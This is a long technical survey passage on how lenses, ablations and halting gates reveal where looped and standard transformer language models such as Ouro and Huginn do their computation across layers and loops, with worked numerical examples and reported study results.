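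Both assumptions become less accurate as the number of layers between the state and the target increases. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) proved that the average Jacobian would be the best linear approximation of the later layers if the states followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Real states aren't exactly Gaussian, and the later layers aren't linear. Yan and colleagues measured the errors from both causes in Qwen3-8B and found that they were smaller for layers closer to the target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that the lens is most informative between about 38 and 92 percent of the model's depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It adds that all these lenses work mainly with single tokens, so they have difficulty showing concepts that have no one-word name.

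### Ouro's apparently empty loops

Wang and Reid fitted Jacobian lenses to Ouro-2.6B by treating its four loops as 192 separate layers. They first aimed every lens at the final state, as one would with an ordinary model. These lenses showed punctuation throughout loops 1 to 3, which on its own could have suggested that Ouro does nothing useful until its last loop.

They then fitted separate lenses aimed at the end of each loop and tested them on the riddle about the currency of the boot-shaped country. In loop 1, the lenses showed "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". In loops 2 through 4, they showed "Italy", a word that doesn't appear in the prompt.

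The first set of lenses had to span up to 191 layers, which could explain why they failed. To test this, Wang and Reid used the lens matrices to map one intermediate state onto a later one and checked whether "Italy" was still readable.

| Path | Layers crossed | Overall similarity (cosine) | "Italy" still readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, middle layers to a later target | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
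| Ouro-2.6B, within one loop | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
| Ouro-2.6B, from loop 2 to loop 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

The mapping from loop 2 to loop 3 preserved the state as a whole better than the mapping in Qwen did, but lost the concept. This suggests that the boundary between loops causes the failure.

Wang and Reid attribute this to Ouro's training, which required the output matrix to give a good prediction at the end of every loop. Each loop therefore converts its results into a form close to words, and the next loop has to convert them back before using them. A single averaged matrix can't represent both conversions.

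The same training makes the logit lens work well at the ends of loops and poorly elsewhere. At the end of loop 3, with 48 layers still to run, the lens's top word matched the model's final top word for 92 percent of tokens. One layer before the end of loop 4, they matched for only 71 percent. A tester who plotted every layer would see the answer appear, partly disappear and return, even if the model had kept it the whole time.

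### Huginn's persistent answer

In Huginn, each Jacobian lens worked only for the one or two loops before its target. Wang and Reid tested this on a single 16-loop run with the prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi. The lens aimed at loop 4 showed "Tokyo" at loops 2 and 3, the lens aimed at loop 8 showed it at loop 7, the lens aimed at loop 12 showed it at loops 10 and 11, and the lens aimed at the final state showed it at loops 14 and 15. Together, the four lenses show that the answer was readable by loop 2 or 3 and persisted through all 16 loops. Someone using only the final-state lens would think that Huginn needs 14 loops to find it.

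Unevenly spaced targets can also make a steady state look like gradual progress. Wang and Reid counted how often words appeared in the readouts for another prompt. With targets at only four points, the count grew with depth, and 32 of the 67 layers they read showed nothing. When they put a target at the end of every loop, no layer was empty and the count stayed roughly level after the first few loops.

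An empty readout can still be informative when a suitable lens fails to find something the model needs. In another version of the boot riddle, Wang and Reid asked which currency the country used before 2002. Ouro correctly answered "lira." "Euro" appeared often in its readouts in loop 2 and less often later, while "Italy" became more frequent with every loop. Huginn wrongly answered "euro," and the readouts from its 67 layers contained almost no trace of Italy.

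### Words that settle in the first loop

A tester can read a looped model's prediction at the end of a loop through the model's own output layers, without a fitted lens. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) did this for eight models. In six of them, including all four versions of Ouro, the top prediction after the first loop was already the final one for 76 to 89 percent of the tokens in the models' own answers. For Huginn, the figure was only 33 percent, and it took 8 to 11 of its 16 loops to reach 90 percent.

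The intermediate predictions don't show that the six models could stop after one loop. If 85 percent of the tokens in a 100-token solution settle in the first loop, the other 15 could include the digits that decide whether the solution is right. Olszowiec and colleagues also read out the predictions for each token in text that the model had already written at full depth. A model that stopped after one loop would write some different words, and its later words would depend on them.

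The loops also keep changing the probabilities after the top word has settled. In the six models, 73 to 88 percent of the total change came after that point, and the top word's lead over the runner-up kept growing. This could make the output more reliable when the model draws its words at random.

*Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, by Luo and Yu (2026), explains how scores can change a lot without affecting the answer. Suppose three options have scores of 4, 2 and 1, and later loops raise them to 9, 6 and 6. Every score has risen by at least 4, but the first option's lead has grown from 2 to 3. A rule based only on how much the gaps between options could change has to allow for the changes favoring the runner-up. Luo and Yu tested Huginn and Ouro-1.4B on multiple-choice questions. When they also considered which options gained, they could identify an answer as safe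 from later changes sooner, by 22 to 34 percent of the total depth on average. They needed the completed run to do this, so the method can't be used to decide when a model should stop.

Early settling also doesn't show that a prediction is correct. Olszowiec and colleagues measured how well each loop predicted the next word of the prompt, where the correct word is known. The reasoning versions of Ouro mostly predicted best in loop 1 or 2. Yet the larger version solves far more olympiad problems with four loops than with one, so how well a loop predicts the text of a question is evidently a poor measure of how well it solves the question.

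### Whether keeping an answer counts as work

In both models, much of the computation in later loops reproduces content that earlier loops had already found. Ouro appears to work out "Italy" again in every loop, and Huginn keeps regenerating "Tokyo" from the re-injected prompt.

The lens's failure at Ouro's loop boundaries doesn't by itself prove that the model works the concept out again, because loop 3 could simply convert loop 2's result into another form with a nonlinear operation that the lens can't follow. Wang and Reid found better evidence when they altered a concept during loop 2 and the later loops partly restored the original. A loop that only converted what it received would have passed on the altered version.

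Whether this counts as work depends on what the model still needs. "Paris" was already Ouro's top word after loop 1, so later loops that rebuild it do no useful work for that token unless they make the answer more reliable. "Italy" is an intermediate result. If the model hasn't yet found the currency, a later loop needs the country, so keeping it available is necessary work.

The same content may also matter to other tokens. Each loop normally reads what the same loop stored for earlier tokens, so loop 3 might rebuild "Italy" at one token without affecting the prediction there, and a later token might then use it in loop 3. To show that the rebuilding has no effect, a tester has to check the whole answer, not just the token where the concept appears.

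Huginn's late loops keep "Tokyo" available, but if the model answers just as reliably when it stops after three loops, the other 13 only maintain a result it could already have used. Wang and Reid leave open whether this repetition helps the models correct their own errors or is overhead that a better design could avoid. If the repetition helps correct errors, full runs should make fewer mistakes than shortened ones over many questions.

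### Checks before calling a loop empty

A readout that shows nothing useful may reflect a problem with the lens. Four checks can catch the most common ones:

1. *Match the lens to the loop.* Aim a Jacobian lens at the end of the loop that contains the state. At loop ends, use the model's own output layers. It also helps to try the lens on a state that is known to contain the answer, since a lens that misses it there can't show that it is missing elsewhere.
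2. *Control for distance.* Compare states that are equally far from their targets. In Huginn this is cheap, because the lenses aimed at loops 8 and 12 are nearly identical (their matrices have a cosine of 0.9991) and one can stand in for the other.
3. *Use a chance baseline.* A randomly chosen word will on average rank halfway down the vocabulary, but many testers report the best rank over several layers and tokens. With 50,000 words and 170 independent readings, the best rank would be about 290 by chance alone. The comparison word should also be of the same kind as the answer, such as another digit or another country.
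4. *Confirm by intervention.* Remove what the lens detects from the state and see whether the answer changes more than when one removes something unrelated. Belrose and colleagues did a test of this kind on the tuned lens in Pythia 410M. They erased directions in the state one at a time, and those with the largest effect on the lens also tended to have the largest effect on the model's output (a rank correlation of 0.89).

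Even a lens that passes these checks can miss content. The Jacobian lens, for example, can't detect content that doesn't yet affect its target. Wang and Reid asked models to keep lists of words in mind, then read an average of 0.7 words from the states of Qwen3.6-27B and 2.4 from those of Ouro-2.6B, a model a tenth of its size. Another way of counting raised the figures to 2.0 and 4.9, so they probably reflect what the lens can detect more than what the models remember. A loop that stores something for later can therefore look the same through the lens as one that does nothing, and a tester has to remove the loop to tell them apart.

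## Checking whether harder inputs use more depth

If a model's later layers do work specific to the problem, its answers to harder inputs should settle at later layers or depend more on late layers. A tester can check this by comparing easy and hard inputs in the same model.

The late layers may be useful even if the tester finds no difference between easy and hard questions, because the model might need all of those layers for every question. If the tester does find a difference, something other than difficulty may have caused it.

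### Making a fair comparison

Counting hops grades difficulty more precisely than asking people how hard a question seems. But questions with more hops are usually longer, so the tester should pad the short ones with irrelevant sentences. A model may also recall the answer to a well-known three-hop question in one step but have to work out an obscure two-hop one. Invented names and facts reduce this problem.

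Confidence is harder to control for. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises steadily from layer 20 to layer 40 on both an easy and a hard question, ending at 0.9 on the easy one and 0.5 on the hard one. If the tester counts an answer as settled once its probability reaches 0.4, the easy question settles at layer 29 and the hard one at layer 36, even though the model worked on both over the same layers. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) warns of this effect in protein models, where unfamiliar proteins probably give a weaker signal, and estimates its size with artificial pairs that differ only in signal strength. With language models, a tester can compare easy and hard questions that end with the same confidence.

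### Measures that stay flat

Csordás and colleagues summarized where a model does its work in a single number, the depth score:

d = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l

Here e_l is the effect that skipping layer l has on later layers when the model processes later tokens. The score is the average layer number, weighted by effect. In a four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 20/10 = 2. If the effects were 1, 2, 3 and 4, it would be 3.

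The score for Llama 3.1 70B didn't rise with difficulty on MATH, a set of competition problems in five difficulty levels, or with the number of hops on MQuAKE, a set of questions whose hop counts are known. Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen 3 models gave the same result.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because each level had only 20 questions. The score also leaves out a layer's effect on the current token, so a late layer that only works out the next word adds nothing to the score. And because the score is an average, it can stay the same when a model uses more layers. For example, effects of 0, 5, 5 and 0 across four layers give a score of 2.5, and so do four effects of 2.5.

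In another, more direct experiment, they replaced one token's state at one layer with an average, uninformative state and measured how much the answer changed. If a model works through a calculation in order, it should need the numbers for the last steps until later layers. In the Llama models, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the network, and none did after that. However, this finding comes from inspecting individual questions.

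The cause may be training rather than the transformer design. When the same researchers trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, later steps of a calculation did use later layers, especially in a model that reuses its layers. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model on the same arithmetic made little difference.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They looked for the point where a model stops building features and starts adjusting its prediction, and located it in three ways. These are the results for two of the base models, as fractions of total depth:

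| Where the change occurs | Model | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates start to strengthen the existing state | 14B | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| | 32B | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum | 14B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| | 32B | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Overlap with the final top five words passes 0.3 | 14B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
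| | 32B | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The tasks range from choosing the sensible continuation of a passage to competition mathematics, but the differences are small and go in both directions. Larger models used more layers before the change, but these made up a roughly similar share of their depth. Models trained to write long chains of thought used no more depth by these measures than the models they were trained from, so Hu and colleagues attribute their better reasoning to the longer text they write. They conclude that models underuse their depth regardless of size, training or task.

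The researchers acknowledge that their measures are crude. For the smallest reasoning model, the divergence measure gave 0.75 on HellaSwag, 0.07 on GSM8K and 0.89 on AIME. These values can't reflect how the model works. The conclusion that models under-use their depth also depends on the assumption that adjusting a prediction is not worthwhile work.

### Family stories with two to ten hops

Curth and colleagues suspected that these studies had missed an effect by grading difficulty loosely and averaging over many tokens. Their own task, the family stories described earlier, was much more controlled. A program generated 100 stories for each length from two to ten hops, with no irrelevant facts. Every story ended with a phrase like "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", so the model had to give the whole answer in one token.

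In most of the smaller models, the logit lens showed accuracy starting to rise at the same layer for every story length. In some of the larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, the rise started several layers earlier on short stories. Comparing where the curves start to rise is better than using a fixed threshold, though a weak signal can still be hard to spot when it first appears.

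They also traced how information moves between tokens:

1. Run the model on a story, then change one relation in it, for example from "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changes.
2. Run the changed story again, but copy in one token's state at one layer from the original run.
3. Measure how far this restores the original answer.

If copying the state of the changed word restores the answer, the information in that word has not yet moved to other tokens. The last token already contains the information needed for the answer if copying its state restores it instead. In longer stories, information generally left the changed word at earlier layers. The models therefore seemed to use more layers on longer stories, partly by starting earlier. A tester who looked only for later settling would miss this, and the depth score might not change either.

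The effect was clearer after fine-tuning. When the researchers trained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories, accuracy on longer stories rose at later layers, especially in the larger models. When they trained only small additions to the attention weights, the lens showed predictions settling at about the same depth for stories of every length. But tracing information between tokens showed that both kinds of model used more layers on longer stories.

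Later settling was no sign of a better method, however. The fully trained models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops, which were longer than any in training. The others kept both their language ability and their accuracy. (Those long stories may contain shortcuts, since the generator fits everyone into three generations and has to add many siblings.)

### Looped models

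Wang and Reid conclude that harder tasks settle later in both Ouro and Huginn. They base this on the prompts described earlier, where Ouro needed one loop for "Paris", two for "Italy" and four for 47 + 38. In Huginn, the boot riddle's country appeared later than "Tokyo", and only weakly. "French" appeared by loop 3 on the question about the currency of the country with the Eiffel Tower.

The pattern fits the prediction, but it comes from a few hand-picked prompts. Nobody measured their difficulty independently, and they mix factual recall with arithmetic. "Italy" and "French" are also intermediate steps, while "Paris" is a final answer.

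Olszowiec and colleagues found almost no effect of difficulty in a larger test of eight looped models. Between the easiest and hardest MATH levels, the number of times the top word changed during the loops differed by less than 0.08 per token, and the share of tokens whose state settled differed by less than 3 percentage points. The one exception was Huginn on arithmetic, where the top word changed 1.3 times per token with one-digit numbers and 1.7 with three-digit numbers.

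The best evidence for the prediction comes from Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*. They fine-tuned Ouro-1.4B to choose among given options without writing anything, and to answer after each of eight loops. They graded each question's difficulty by how many of three non-looped models answered it correctly. They counted an answer as settled at the first loop after which it no longer changed.

| Non-looped models that were right | Average loop at which the answer settled |
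|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 2.8 |

The last row breaks the pattern because the model often kept its wrong first answer to the hardest questions. An answer that settles early can therefore mean that the question is easy or that the model made no progress on it.

Gan and colleagues also varied the number of steps directly. In their "liar chains", each person says that another lies or tells the truth, and the model has to decide whether the last person is truthful. They trained a model on chains of up to 8 steps. It stayed at least 75 percent accurate on chains of up to 3 steps after one loop, 6 after two and 11 after four. Longer chains settled later, and the model needed the extra loops to solve them, so the late changes were useful. Longer chains were also longer texts, but text length alone doesn't explain why extra loops made them solvable.

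### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, turned settling depth into a measure of effort for a whole written answer. They call it the deep-thinking ratio, and compute it like this:

1. For each token the model writes, use the logit lens to get a prediction p_l from every layer l.
2. Compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p_l and the last layer's prediction p_L. With H for entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, it equals H((p_L + p_l)/2) − ½H(p_L) − ½H(p_l). Measured in bits, it is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they have no words in common.
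3. Find the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less. This is the token's settling depth.
4. Count the token as "deep-thinking" if it settles in roughly the last 15 percent of layers, starting from 0.85 times the number of layers, rounded up.
5. Divide the number of deep-thinking tokens by the number of tokens in the answer.

If the last layer gives a word a probability of 100 percent, the divergence reaches 0.5 when an earlier layer gives that word a probability of about 30 percent.

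In a model with 10 layers, 0.85 × 10 = 8.5, so only tokens that settle at layers 9 or 10 count. Here are four invented tokens with their divergences:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "and" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 3 |
| "=" | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 6 |
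| "13" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 9 |
| "so" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 4 |

Only "13" counts, so the ratio is 1/4, or 25 percent. The rule uses the first crossing, which means "so" counts as settled at layer 4, even though its prediction then moved away from the final one and returned only at layer 9. If a token had to stay below 0.5 to count as settled, the ratio would be 50 percent.

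In a response from GPT-OSS-120B, the model's predictions for words like "and" and "is" settled in early layers, while those for answers and the tokens after "+" or "=" settled in late layers. This is what we would expect if late layers did the calculating.

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants on three mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions, with 25 answers per question. Across the 32 combinations of model and question set, the ratio's average correlation with accuracy was 0.687. The average was 0.605 for self-certainty, which measures how far a model's predictions are from giving every word the same probability. For token count it was −0.594, meaning that longer answers were usually less accurate, so preferring short answers would have done nearly as well as using the ratio.

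These correlations are less impressive than they sound because each comes from only five points. The researchers sorted the answers by ratio, split them into five equal groups and compared the groups' accuracy. If the groups' ratios were evenly spaced and their accuracies were 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64 percent, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though the ratio would barely help predict whether a given answer is right. With five points, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, and only 12 of the 32 correlations are that high.

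Still, 30 of the 32 correlations are positive, which would be surprising if there were no relationship. The exceptions are GPT-OSS-20B at its medium reasoning setting (−0.192) and Qwen3-30B-Thinking (−0.657), both on AIME 2024. The choice of divergence also matters, since switching to Kullback–Leibler divergence changed the correlation for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025 from 0.869 to −0.698.

The groups also mix answers to different questions, so easy questions might produce answers with higher ratios. Another experiment avoids this problem by comparing 48 answers to the same question. The researchers took a majority vote among the half with the highest ratios. For GPT-OSS-120B, this scored between 0 and 2 points higher than a vote among all 48 and used about half as many tokens. But they computed the ratio from only the first 50 tokens, before the model had done much of the problem, and this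 worked at least as well as using the full answer. The ratio may be a useful filter, but it seems unlikely to work by measuring total effort.

The ratio measures the share of tokens that settle late, not the total amount of late computation. In one pair of answers to the same AIME question, the wrong answer had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9 percent, or about 3,850 late-settling tokens. The right answer had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0 percent, or about 710 late-settling tokens. Raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning setting lowered the ratio but improved accuracy.

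Late settling may also reflect uncertainty. In SanSi, 82.2 percent of the answers that never changed after loop 1 were right, compared with 35.6 percent of those that settled only at loop 8. If late settling were a sign of good reasoning, the answers that settled later should have been right more often. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that better reasoning models become confident about each token at later layers, but its measure assigns the last layer to any token that never passes the confidence threshold, so some of the apparent depth could be uncertainty.

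### Why the results conflict

The studies that found little effect mostly averaged over many tokens, while Curth et al. and Gan et al. looked at a single answer that the model had to give immediately. Most words in a hard solution are still easy to predict. If 5 tokens out of 100 settle three loops later, the average rises by only 0.15 loops. A model that writes out its reasoning can also handle a harder problem by writing more steps, without needing more depth for any of them. This would explain why reasoning models don't appear deeper, and why the deep-thinking ratio falls at higher reasoning settings.

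Training probably accounts for much of the rest. The effects were clearest in models trained on the task itself. Curth and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose model has fewer layers available for a hard problem because it needs some for ordinary language processing.

On balance, models can learn to use more depth on harder inputs, but ordinary pretrained models seem to do so only modestly, and mainly when they have to answer immediately. A better test would vary the number of reasoning hops while keeping length and final confidence the same, then remove the late layers to see whether accuracy falls more on the harder questions.

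## Skipping steps and stopping early inside the model

The most direct way to find out whether an answer depends on a step is to remove the step and run the rest of the model. Lenses and measurements of movement only record what happens in a normal run. They can pick up a word like "Italy" that no later layer uses, or miss something the answer needs. If the tester changes only one step, any difference in the answer must come from that change.

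An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because later steps may have repaired the damage or the tester may have removed too little. A changed answer can also mislead, since the model may have failed only because the altered state was unlike any that occurred in training.

### Three ways to remove computation

1. *Skip a layer or loop.* Copy the state that enters the step to its exit, so that h(s+1) = h(s), and let the later layers run on the result.
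2. *Replace a state with an average.* Average the states at one layer over many prompts and tokens, and substitute this average for one token's state. It contains almost nothing about the current prompt.
3. *Stop at step k and decode.* Turn the state after step k into a prediction and leave out everything that follows.

Skipping a layer can make it look more important than it is. Suppose a layer adds about 5 to one number on every prompt, varying by only 0.1, and the next layer relies on that 5. Skipping the layer may ruin the answer, even though almost everything it added was constant. Replacing what the layer adds with its average, 5, would remove only the part that depends on the prompt.

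Skipping can also make a step look less important than it is. Suppose loops 3 and 4 can each finish the sum 47 + 38. If the tester skips only one of them, the other finishes the sum, so each loop looks idle when tested alone. But a model that stops after loop 2 gets the sum wrong. To show that several steps are idle, a tester has to skip them all at once.

### Late layers that refine the next word

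Csordás and colleagues used skipping to find out which layers of Llama 3.1 70B build on each other. They ran each prompt once normally and once with layer s skipped, then compared what every later layer l added to the residual stream:

change in layer l = ‖u(l) − ū(l)‖ / ‖u(l)‖

Here u(l) is layer l's addition in the normal run, and ū(l) is its addition in the run without layer s. A value of 0 means layer l's addition was the same in both runs, and a value of 1 means the change was as large as the original addition. The measure is the largest value over all tokens and prompts, because an average could hide a layer that matters only occasionally.

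Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what many later layers did. Skipping one in the second half barely changed what later layers did, but it changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an early layer. This is possible if the late layers work independently of each other. For example, suppose three late layers each use the same information from the middle of the model and add 1 to the lead "Paris" has over other tokens. Skipping any one of them cuts the lead from 3 to 2 but doesn't change what the other two add.

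In another version of the experiment, the researchers skipped a layer only for tokens up to a chosen point in the text, then measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect on those later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. The other layers in that half don't seem to compute intermediate results that are used at later tokens.

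The late layers therefore refine the current prediction, and they aren't idle in the sense that the model's output depends on them. The value of this refinement depends on the application. Csordás and colleagues consider it wasteful to use half a model to match exact probabilities when most applications need only the top few words to be right. They also cite earlier work by other researchers, who found that removing half of a model's layers had little effect on MMLU but a larger effect on mathematics.

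The late layers may be closer to idle while the model reads a prompt, because nobody uses its predictions at any prompt token except the last. But the researchers skipped only one layer at a time, on ten math word problems, so their results don't show that the model could skip the whole second half of its layers for the earlier prompt tokens.

Training may partly explain this division of labor. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic, the models that had to predict only the answers used more of their layers on the answers than models that also had to predict the questions. The questions were random, so predicting them mostly means estimating a probability distribution, which may take up layers that could have done arithmetic. The evidence is limited because the researchers tested this by replacing states with averages in only four examples.

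### Edits that later loops undo

In a looped model, an edit can fail to change the answer because a later loop restores what the tester removed. Wang and Reid showed this by deleting single concepts. The Jacobian lens gives each word a direction d in the state, with length 1, and the edit removes whatever lies along it:

h → h − (h · d)d

Removing the direction (0, 1) from the state (3, 4) gives (3, 0). Such edits were applied to the middle layers of Ouro-2.6B's loops, on prompts the model had answered correctly.

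| What the edit removed | Where | Answers still correct |
|---|---|---|
| The concept in the question | Loops 2 to 4 | 71% |
| The concept in the question | Loop 2 only | 100% (42 of 42) |
| The ten word directions that best reconstruct the state | Loop 2 only | 14% (6 of 42) |

The third test shows that the answer depends heavily on the state that loop 2 passes on. The second test alone would probably have led someone to conclude that loop 2 contributes nothing. Loops 3 and 4 can restore one missing concept, but not the ten directions together. Removing ten random word directions left 87 to 97 percent of answers intact in all the models tested, so the damage didn't come simply from removing ten directions.

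These edits damage the output of loop 2 instead of skipping the loop, so even the third result doesn't prove that Ouro needs loop 2. If the model had skipped loop 2, loop 3 would have received the undamaged output of loop 1.

Wang and Reid also replaced one concept with another and checked whether the answer changed to match. For instance, a tester might replace "Italy" with "Japan" and see whether the currency becomes the yen. The swap worked in 38 percent of 192 trials when they applied it in loops 2, 3 and 4 together, but in 21, 29 and 25 percent when they applied it in loop 2, 3 or 4 alone.

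Swaps in loop 2 and loop 4 failed for different reasons. When a loop 2 swap failed, the new answer typically ranked 7th at the end of that loop, but the later loops rebuilt the old answer. By the end of loop 4, the old answer was back in first place and the new one had fallen to 44th. Rebuilding can't explain the loop 4 failures because no loop follows. The old answer was already in first place by then, and the swap typically raised the new one only to 11th.

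An edit to Ouro therefore usually has to cover all the remaining loops to have its full effect. But swaps between countries worked in about 30 of 48 trials whichever loops Wang and Reid edited, possibly because the directions for different countries are further apart than those for different months.

Huginn behaves differently. Wang and Reid edited three groups of loops in its 16-loop run, each through a lens fitted for that group. Editing only the last group worked exactly as well as editing all three, but swaps in the middle group succeeded only 3 percent of the time. Removing ten directions from the last group left none of 28 answers correct, while doing the same to the middle group left 27 correct.

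This could be partly a limitation of the lens, since its directions are valid only for about two loops before its target. But the prompt swaps described earlier gave the same figure without using lens directions. Stopping the run early is a better test of whether the model's middle loops are idle than damaging a loop when the model still has time to recover.

### Rules for stopping

An operator can easily stop a looped model after a fixed number of loops. Varying the number by token requires an exit rule for judging, from only the loops already run, whether the remaining ones will matter.

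Huginn's exit rule needs no extra training. According to *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026), the rule stops looping on a token once the Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive predictions falls below 5 × 10⁻⁴. Suppose two words share all the probability, and one more loop raises the top word from 90 to 91 percent. The divergence is about 0.0006, which is above the threshold, so the model runs another loop. The rule can stop too early if a prediction barely changes in one loop but would change more in later ones. It also adds computation, because reading a prediction requires running the closing layers and the output matrix.

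Ouro has a learned gate instead. After each loop t, a small linear layer reads the state and gives λ(t), the probability of stopping now if the token hasn't stopped already. The probability of stopping exactly at loop t is

p(t) = λ(t) · (1 − λ(1)) · … · (1 − λ(t−1))

and the last loop gets whatever probability is left. The token stops at the first loop where the running total of p reaches a threshold that the operator chooses. Suppose the gate gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 after the first three loops. The chances of stopping at loops 1 to 4 are then 10, 36, 32.4 and 21.6 percent, and the running totals are 10, 46, 78.4 and 100 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent the token stops at loop 3, and with 90 percent it runs all four loops, although the average of the distribution is only 2.7.

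Zhu and colleagues trained the gate in two stages. In the first, they trained it together with the rest of the model, using p(t) to weight the prediction error at each loop. Later loops usually predict better, so the gate gives them more weight. They then get more training and improve further, which can continue until the gate always selects the last loop. To prevent this, they added a reward for spreading the probability over several loops.

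In the second stage, they froze the model and trained only the gate. The target was a probability of continuing:

w = σ(50 · (I − 0.005))

I is the amount by which the latest loop reduced the prediction error, or zero if the error rose, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The gate's target probability of continuing is 99 percent if the loop reduced the error by 0.1, but still 44 percent if the loop brought no improvement.

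The targets therefore make the gate cautious about stopping. Suppose the gate gives almost no chance of stopping after loop 1, then a 56 percent chance after each of loops 2 and 3, which is the target for a useless loop. The cumulative chance of stopping by the end of loop 3 is 81 percent. With a threshold of 90 percent, the token would run all four loops even though none after the first had helped. The operator can correct for this by lowering the threshold.

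On MMLU, Ouro's gate did better than stopping every question at the same loop. Zhu and colleagues measured about 66 percent accuracy at an average of 2.5 loops when the gate was trained in both stages, and about 64 percent when it was trained in only the first. Running all four loops gave 67.35 percent. A rule that stopped when the state changed by less than a set amount came within one or two percentage points of the fully trained gate.

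### Whether gates track useful computation

A gate trained with the model sets when the model stops, but it also determines how much training each loop receives, which changes the states the gate selects from. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, separated these two effects. They trained small models on arithmetic modulo 23, with up to ten operations per expression and up to six loops. Some models were trained with a gate, and others with fixed weights on the loops. After training, the second group was given a simple rule that stopped the model once the top answer had a large enough lead in score. The table shows the average number of loops needed to reach 95 percent accuracy.

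| Training and stopping rule | Training favored early loops | Training favored no loop |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, stop on a large lead | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Gate trained with the model, one linear layer | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Gate trained with the model, two layers | 3.6 | 4.3 |

The learned gates responded to difficulty, giving expressions with more operations a higher chance of later exits. But one of the models trained with a gate scored only 76 percent even with all six loops, while a model trained with fixed weights scored 100 percent.

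Popescu and colleagues froze the models and fitted new gates to test whether the problem was in the gate or the states. A new gate stopped early with almost no loss of accuracy on a model trained with fixed weights, but on a model trained with a gate, the new gate did no better than the old one. The gates could therefore learn when to stop, and the problem was in the states that joint training had produced. But fixed weights can also cause problems, because when the researchers put nearly all the weight on the first loop, the later loops got worse and the model's maximum accuracy fell.

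Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, found a related problem in language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and eight loops. One training method blends the states from all the loops, weighted by the gate, and scores only the prediction from the blend. Gates trained this way predicted that tokens needed fewer than four loops on average. But when tokens stopped at a cumulative probability of 90 percent, they ran for 7.6 to 7.9 loops, because the last loop usually held more than a tenth of the probability. Stopping earlier made predictions much worse, because training had never scored a prediction from any single loop's state. Scoring every loop separately solved this, but only with a strong penalty for late stopping.

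Wu and colleagues also tested directly whether the working gates gave more loops to the right tokens. They kept the loop counts a gate had set but assigned them to tokens at random. The model lost about two-fifths of its lead over a model without a gate that ran the same average number of loops. Much of the remaining lead came from a weakness in the comparison model, which had rarely trained with so few loops. After they retrained that model at shallower depths, the lead shrank to about a third of its original size, and most of what was left came from giving the right tokens more loops. The gate therefore did track useful computation, though the gain was small.

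The evidence on Ouro's own gate is mixed. Popescu and colleagues compared it with the best of several simple rules across 12 model-benchmark pairs. The simple rule was more accurate in five, used fewer loops in seven and did both in three. Most accuracy differences were under one point.

Even the ranking of exit rules can depend on how the tester sets the thresholds. Pagadala compared Ouro-1.4B's gate with a small added predictor, trained to judge whether the answer would still change. Both had to stay within one point of four-loop accuracy on the questions used to choose the thresholds. On 8,517 new questions, the gate saved more loops than the predictor, by 2.2 percent of the four-loop total. When Pagadala also required the accuracy loss to stay under one point after allowing for chance in the selection of questions, the predictor saved more, by 5.3 percent. However, the predictor was no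 better than an untrained rule based on the change between successive predictions.

### From hindsight to real savings

"The depth a model needs" can refer to three different numbers: the earliest loop at which the model could have stopped, the loop at which its gate stops it, and the number of loops the hardware runs.

The earliest loop at which the model could stop without changing its final top prediction can be identified only after a full run. For most words in Ouro's answers it would be loop 1, since the top prediction has already settled by then. No exit rule can be relied on to stop at this same point, because after loop 1 nobody knows which words will change.

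Olszowiec and colleagues found that Ouro's gate stops much later, 3.2 to 4.1 loops after the top word has settled. A gap this large is possible only if Ouro runs for more than its usual four loops, where its gate may be less reliable. Some of those extra loops may still be useful, since they can raise the probability of the top word or supply information to later tokens.

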